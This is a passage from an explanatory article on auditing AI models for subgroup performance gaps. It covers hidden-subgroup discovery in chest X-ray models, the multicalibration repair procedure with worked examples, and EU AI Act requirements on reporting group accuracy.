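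A bad model can pass this comparison, a serious weakness that the researchers acknowledge. Suppose the model in the example predicted that nobody has the disease. Its accuracy would be 84% in group A and 67.5% in group B. Reweighting the population to match group B would again give 67.5%, so the comparison would show no problem even though the model misses every sick person. Matching on scores can also miss a bad model, because calibration within groups is a weak standard. The researchers recommend using controlled comparisons alongside ordinary results for each group. Both can mislead if the sample is unrepresentative.

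Unadjusted gaps are also worth reporting for a practical reason. A patient with a missed diagnosis is no better off if the error has a statistical explanation. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, argue that a hospital can act on a gap before anyone has explained it, by sending the affected patients to a specialist and monitoring the model's results for them. The two positions are compatible, because an unadjusted gap shows where predictions are unreliable, while a controlled comparison helps determine whether a different model would improve them.

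### Finding groups that nobody recorded

Bissoto and colleagues looked for groups that do not appear in patient records. They trained a network to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They then combined its predictions with a description of each image from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, and used a clustering method to sort similar images into 15 groups. They fitted the clusters on one set of images and measured accuracy on another, which guards against groups whose accuracy looks low only by chance.

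The groups contained between 223 and 4,354 test images. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%, compared with 80% to 94% for groups based on recorded attributes such as sex, age, race and other illnesses. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98%. In one group, which contained a disproportionate number of men with a high body mass index, the model found only about a tenth of the enlarged hearts.

The widest gaps arise partly because the clusters depend on the model's own predictions. The group with 61% accuracy consisted almost entirely of images the network had classed as cardiomegaly. In such a group, sensitivity must be close to 100% and specificity close to zero, and accuracy is the fraction of positive predictions that are correct. The network's overall results imply that about 60% of its positive predictions were right. The group's low accuracy therefore mostly reflects the model's ordinary rate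 of false alarms, rather than unusually poor performance on a particular kind of patient.

Other groups were easier to interpret. Bissoto and colleagues compared each group's records with everyone else's and found that the angle of the X-ray and the presence of medical devices distinguished the groups more strongly than demographic attributes did. Several groups had no clear explanation. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical data, the gaps were about as wide but the groups were different. Four of the 15 were now associated with lung disease. The method therefore finds one of many possible useful ways to divide the patients.

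They also tested it by adding two artificial marks to images, each more often when the patient was sick. The clusters separated all four combinations of the marks, so the method can recover hidden groups when their effect is strong. They then used group DRO to improve results for a cluster in which many patients had pacemakers. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on the 200 test images with separate pacemaker labels. With so few images, a gain of this size could easily be chance.

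### Multicalibration as audit and repair

An audit can also correct the model as it goes. The computer scientists Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced *multicalibration* in 2018. It requires a model's scores to match the observed rates in every group on a chosen list, at every level of score. The groups may overlap. The basic procedure is a loop:

1. Divide the scores into bands, such as 0.3 to 0.4.
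2. For each group and band, compare the average score with the observed rate of the outcome.
3. If they differ by more than a tolerance α, shift the scores of the people in that group and band by the difference.
4. Repeat until no group and band differ by more than α.

Suppose 1,000 people have a score of 0.3 and 300 of them have the outcome, so the score is correct on average. But among the 100 older women in this group, 50 have the outcome, so the audit raises their scores to 0.5. Of the other 900 people, 250 have the outcome, a rate of about 0.28, so a later pass may lower their scores slightly.

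The loop must end, because each repair makes the model more accurate overall. If the people concerned make up a share s of the population and their scores shift by d, the mean squared error falls by

s × d²

The error can't fall below zero, and it starts at no more than 1 for scores between 0 and 1. If the audit ignores any combination of group and band that contains less than 1% of the population, and α is 0.05, there can be at most 1 / (0.01 × 0.05²) = 40,000 repairs. The actual number is usually far smaller. Liu and colleagues' result on calibration suggests that a well-trained model may need few repairs in large groups.

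The finished model is calibrated to within α for every group and band that the audit covers. Calibration may not hold for groups missing from the list, and it doesn't equalise accuracy between groups. Applying the repairs also requires knowing who belongs to each group. If membership can't be inferred from the features and the law forbids using it, the repairs are impossible.

The procedure needs a lot of data. Measuring a rate near one half to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 people. With ten score bands, a group needs about 3,850 people even if they are spread evenly. If the group makes up 1% of the population, a representative sample would need about 385,000 people to include that many of its members. Adding groups raises the number needed in each band only slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of checks. But if the audit keeps reusing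 the same data, its repairs can start to fit chance patterns, so the developer needs fresh data or statistical safeguards.

Checking every group is slow when the groups include all combinations of many features. Developers can instead train a second model to predict the first model's errors. If the second model succeeds on new cases, it has found people whose scores are systematically wrong. A failure doesn't rule out such a group, because this type of model may be unable to detect it.

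### European Union rules on group performance

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires the instructions for such a system to state, "when appropriate", its performance for the specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used. The Commission's *Annex 4* text also requires technical documentation to include the system's accuracy for those groups. Neither provision sets a minimum accuracy for any group or requires equal results across groups. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) widened the circumstances in which developers and users of AI systems may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. It also postponed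 the high-risk rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most of the technical standards that would help developers comply are still unfinished.
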